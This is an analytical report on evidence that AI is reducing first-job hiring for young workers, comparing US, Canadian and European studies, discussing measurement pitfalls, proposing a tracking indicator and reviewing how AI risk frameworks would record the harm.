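The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do (their exposure to AI) and divided them into five groups.

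Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed jobs as in the other three groups, every 1,000 young workers in them would have become 1,100. Instead there were 890, which is 19 percent fewer. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 percent.

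Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment is a poor measure of how they fared. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes a similar change in France, where permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do the work or assist with it. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

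Getting a job at a firm can become much harder even if its headcount stays the same. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and ten leave and ten join each year. If only six leave and the firm hires six replacements, it still has 100 employees but 40 percent fewer openings. The harm falls on people who don't appear in the firm's records, and the existing staff may even feel more secure.

Other studies found less evidence of this harm. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) used Statistics Canada's monthly survey of workers and found that employment grew by roughly 5 percent for people aged 15 to 29 and 10 percent for those aged 30 to 49 between November 2022 and December 2025. Jobs exposed to AI did not grow significantly more slowly than other jobs in either age group. A newer Statistics Canada study, reported in CityNews Toronto's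 *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Norway should be a good place to look for an effect, because 35 percent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) attributes most of the fall in job adverts to a weaker economy, but also reports that young people were finding it harder to get jobs in fields related to AI, while employment of older workers rose.

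Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured exposure and age. For the main American measure, the language model GPT-4 was used to rate how easily AI could do each task in an occupation. The Canadian measure is based on experts' judgments of how well AI can imitate human abilities, such as writing, memory and physical strength. It also separates jobs that AI might replace from jobs it would probably assist. The first group includes shop assistants as well as software engineers.

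The age groups matter even more. In the American data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth for workers aged 22 to 25, but only about 5 points for those aged 26 to 30. A Canadian group covering ages 15 to 29 combines both of these age groups with teenagers in part-time jobs, so a similar decline could be hard to see. Mehdi and Frenette did find one similar pattern among coders, where the number under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew.

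### Other explanations for the American gap

Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing gets more expensive, firms put off expanding, and they usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. This hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed their hiring. Either change could reduce the number of junior office jobs even without AI.

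Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. When they adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the relative fall for the youngest workers changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also made little difference. The interest rate test isn't conclusive, because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

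Earlier over-hiring is a better explanation for part of the trend. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. A return to normal after the pandemic boom explains the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17, which took exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 level.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result most. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need a degree, and the adjustment halves the relative fall, from about 18 points to 9. The adjustment is correct if the pandemic damaged students' education and made graduates less attractive to employers, since that is unrelated to AI. But AI may replace graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

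The researchers also found better evidence for AI's role than the timing. They used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of the youngest workers fell in the first group, but there was no similar fall in the second. Neither interest rates nor over-hiring would obviously produce that pattern.

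The 19 percent figure may not apply to the whole country. The sample includes few firms with under ten employees, and young people may have found work at firms outside it. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large government survey, where the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. A change in how the government weighted its survey may explain some of the difference in other industries.

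Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but don't claim that AI caused it. AI probably explains some of it, especially in office work, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

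### What a comparison can miss

Most of these studies rely on some form of difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group. With the American figures, the calculation is:

−11 − 10 = −21 percentage points

The 19 percent shortfall comes from dividing 890 by 1,100 instead of subtracting. Both calculations assume that, without AI, exposed jobs would have grown as fast as the other jobs did, and that AI had no effect on those other jobs.

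The second assumption is doubtful. A shop that isn't exposed to AI may hire fewer people because local office workers have less money to spend. Shops and restaurants can also end up with more young workers, if people who can't find office work take jobs there. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 young workers, of whom 570 start in exposed jobs, as in the American sample. In every row, employment ends up 11 percent lower in exposed jobs and 10 percent higher in other jobs, so difference-in-differences always gives −21 points.

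| What AI does | Growth without AI, in both groups | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on other jobs | Jobs missing per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects exposed jobs only | 10% | −21 points | None | 120 |
| Also reduces hiring elsewhere | 15% | −26 points | −5 points | 170 |
| Pushes young people into other jobs | 5% | −16 points | +5 points | 70 |

The same data are therefore consistent with 70 missing jobs or with 170. If AI had cut jobs in both groups by the same amount, the method would have shown no effect, however large the cut.

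This complicates the Canadian finding that youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy is the natural explanation, but a harm that had spread through the whole labour market would produce much the same pattern. Mehdi and Frenette point out that their low-exposure group, which includes cashiers, may face a higher risk from older kinds of automation, so it isn't free of technological change either.

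Judging by figures on AI use, the weak economy is the more likely cause. In 2024–2025, 12 percent of Canadian businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services, and about 6 percent of those, or fewer than one in 100 of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of it. Some firms may not count unfilled posts as cuts, but the true share would have to be many times higher to explain a fall across the whole economy.

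Comparing places that adopted AI at different speeds can help, because a harm that spreads from offices to shops would appear in the total for each place. In the American data, employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that used Claude most relative to the size of their workforce. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

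### From a worry to a number

"AI is taking young people's jobs" is too vague to track. Anyone who wants to track this harm, or any other diffuse harm, has to make six choices. One reasonable set for first jobs would be:

1. **Definition:** fewer people aged 22 to 25 get a first job in an occupation because employers use AI instead.
2. **Indicator:** the number of people that age whom employers hire each quarter, per 1,000 in the population, with separate figures for exposed and other occupations.
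3. **Baseline:** the average for 2018 and 2019.
4. **Comparison:** young people in less exposed occupations, and older workers in the same exposed ones.
5. **Threshold for action:** a shortfall of 15 percent that lasts a year.
6. **Owner:** a statistical office that publishes the figure, and a named minister who must respond when it crosses the threshold.

The indicator should count hires rather than headcounts, which hardly changed in the French data. Wages would also be a poor measure, because base pay in the American data hardly differed by age or exposure. Dividing hires by population matters in a country like Canada, where immigration recently changed the number of young people looking for work.

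Even a good indicator doesn't quite match the definition. A 24-year-old who moves from one bank to another counts as a hire but hasn't found a first job. A tax authority could fix this by checking whether each recruit had worked full-time before. The causal part of the definition, "because employers use AI", is harder to measure, and only the comparison groups provide evidence about it.

The size of the harm depends on the baseline. The relative fall in exposed occupations is about 30 points when measured from the mid-2020 peak, but 17 when measured from 2018–2019. The pandemic moved the gap by 13 points before ChatGPT existed, so a threshold of 10 could easily cause a false alarm.

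The formula also has to be fixed in advance. With the data to July 2025, the simple comparison gives a shortfall of 15 percent, which would have reached the threshold. An earlier version of the American study used the same month's data but adjusted for shocks to individual firms, and its headline figure was 13 percent, which is below the threshold. If the owner could choose between the two formulas after seeing the results, the owner could decide whether the threshold had been reached.

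Governments could adopt some policies before economists agree on the cause. A subsidy for apprenticeships could help young people whether AI or interest rates had reduced the number of first jobs. A tax on replacing staff with AI would make sense only if AI was responsible, so a government should require stronger evidence for the tax than for the subsidy.

### The same harm in seven frameworks

The table shows how each of the seven frameworks handles a shortage of first jobs. The two laws have separate rows because they treat the shortage differently.

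| Framework | Can it be entered? | Under which name? | How is it scored? | Does anything follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and MIT's harm scale | Only as an issue | A concern about lost jobs | It isn't, because the scale rates incidents | No |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | No score, only codes for cause, intent and timing | No |
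| MIT expert survey | Yes, within a broader risk | Inequality and unemployment | 11% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations | No one has to act |
| UK risk registers | Yes, in the chronic one | A lack of training opportunities, in the entry on AI | No score | The entry calls for monitoring but lists no measure on jobs |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | None | No score | No |
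| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Possibly | A risk to economic security | The developer estimates likelihood and severity if it decides the risk is systemic | Only if the developer decides that |
| California's law | No, because there is no single incident | None | No score | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, as an early step | AI's replacement of human work | No score, but proposed indicators such as people's share of income | No |

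None of the frameworks has a category for first jobs alone. The repository's category also covers exploitative working conditions and general inequality, so a change in its importance would be weak evidence about beginners. A coder could also choose the repository's category for the devaluation of human effort, particularly for young artists and writers.

Part of this harm could enter the AI Incident Database, depending on how employers cut jobs. If a bank withdrew 50 job offers and announced that a chatbot would do the work, an editor could probably record an incident because there would be a date, a system and 50 identifiable victims. If the bank instead advertised 50 fewer posts the following year, just as many people would miss out, but there would be no incident to record.

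In the expert survey, the score depends on what young people do when they can't get a first job. Suppose AI removes 500,000 junior jobs that pay $40,000 a year. If the people who would have taken them earn nothing, they lose $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, which is the survey's catastrophic threshold. If they all find other work at $30,000, they lose $25 billion over the same period, which falls into the gap below that threshold. Neither figure includes the training they missed, which could reduce their earnings long after the survey's five years.

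OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the larger loss could reach that threshold in about ten years. But OpenAI wouldn't track the loss, because no test of a model can measure how employers will use it.

Of these frameworks, only the EU's code could impose duties on developers for this harm, though a developer could avoid them by pointing out that older models also do junior office work. A developer that accepted that the risk is systemic could start its assessment with the payroll studies.

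### Who tracks it now

The people who measure youth employment mostly work outside these frameworks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish a set of AI Economic Indicators and update the payroll results every month. They chose payroll data because it is recent, detailed enough to separate workers by age and occupation, and based on records rather than survey responses. However, their sample doesn't represent every kind of employer.

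Statistical offices have made the opposite choice. Statistics Canada's survey of workers is designed to represent the ten provinces, and Mehdi and Frenette could use results going back to 2015 to check for older trends. But surveys contain few people of any one age in any one occupation, so small changes are hard to detect. Statistics Canada also measures AI use directly, and *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (Hahmann and Lovei, 2026) describes which Canadian workers use AI in their jobs.

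Central banks already monitor the labour market, and have adapted the data they collect to study AI. The Bank of Canada compares how often unemployed people find jobs with how often workers lose or leave them. It finds that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI has risen since 2019, mainly because people have more trouble getting hired. At the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais report on questions about AI put to some 7,000 firms that already take part in a monthly business survey. The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Their answers could give an early warning if firms can predict their own hiring accurately.

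The choice of age group matters even in data that don't measure AI. Figures from the ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, show that employment growth among young workers has turned negative in recent quarters, while growth among those aged 25 to 29 has picked up. An indicator that combined the two groups could show almost no change.

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use AI but contains no employment records. ADP's payroll records don't show AI use, and because the firms in them are anonymous, researchers can't match a firm's hiring to its own use of AI and have to compare whole occupations or states instead. A statistical office with access to both payroll records and firms' survey answers about AI could check whether the firms that adopted AI fastest also hired the fewest beginners, though it would still have to account for other differences between the firms.

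The Stanford indicators already include a number, a baseline and a comparison group. They have no threshold for action, and a university can't make a minister respond when one is crossed. A labour ministry could add a threshold and a requirement to respond without collecting new data.
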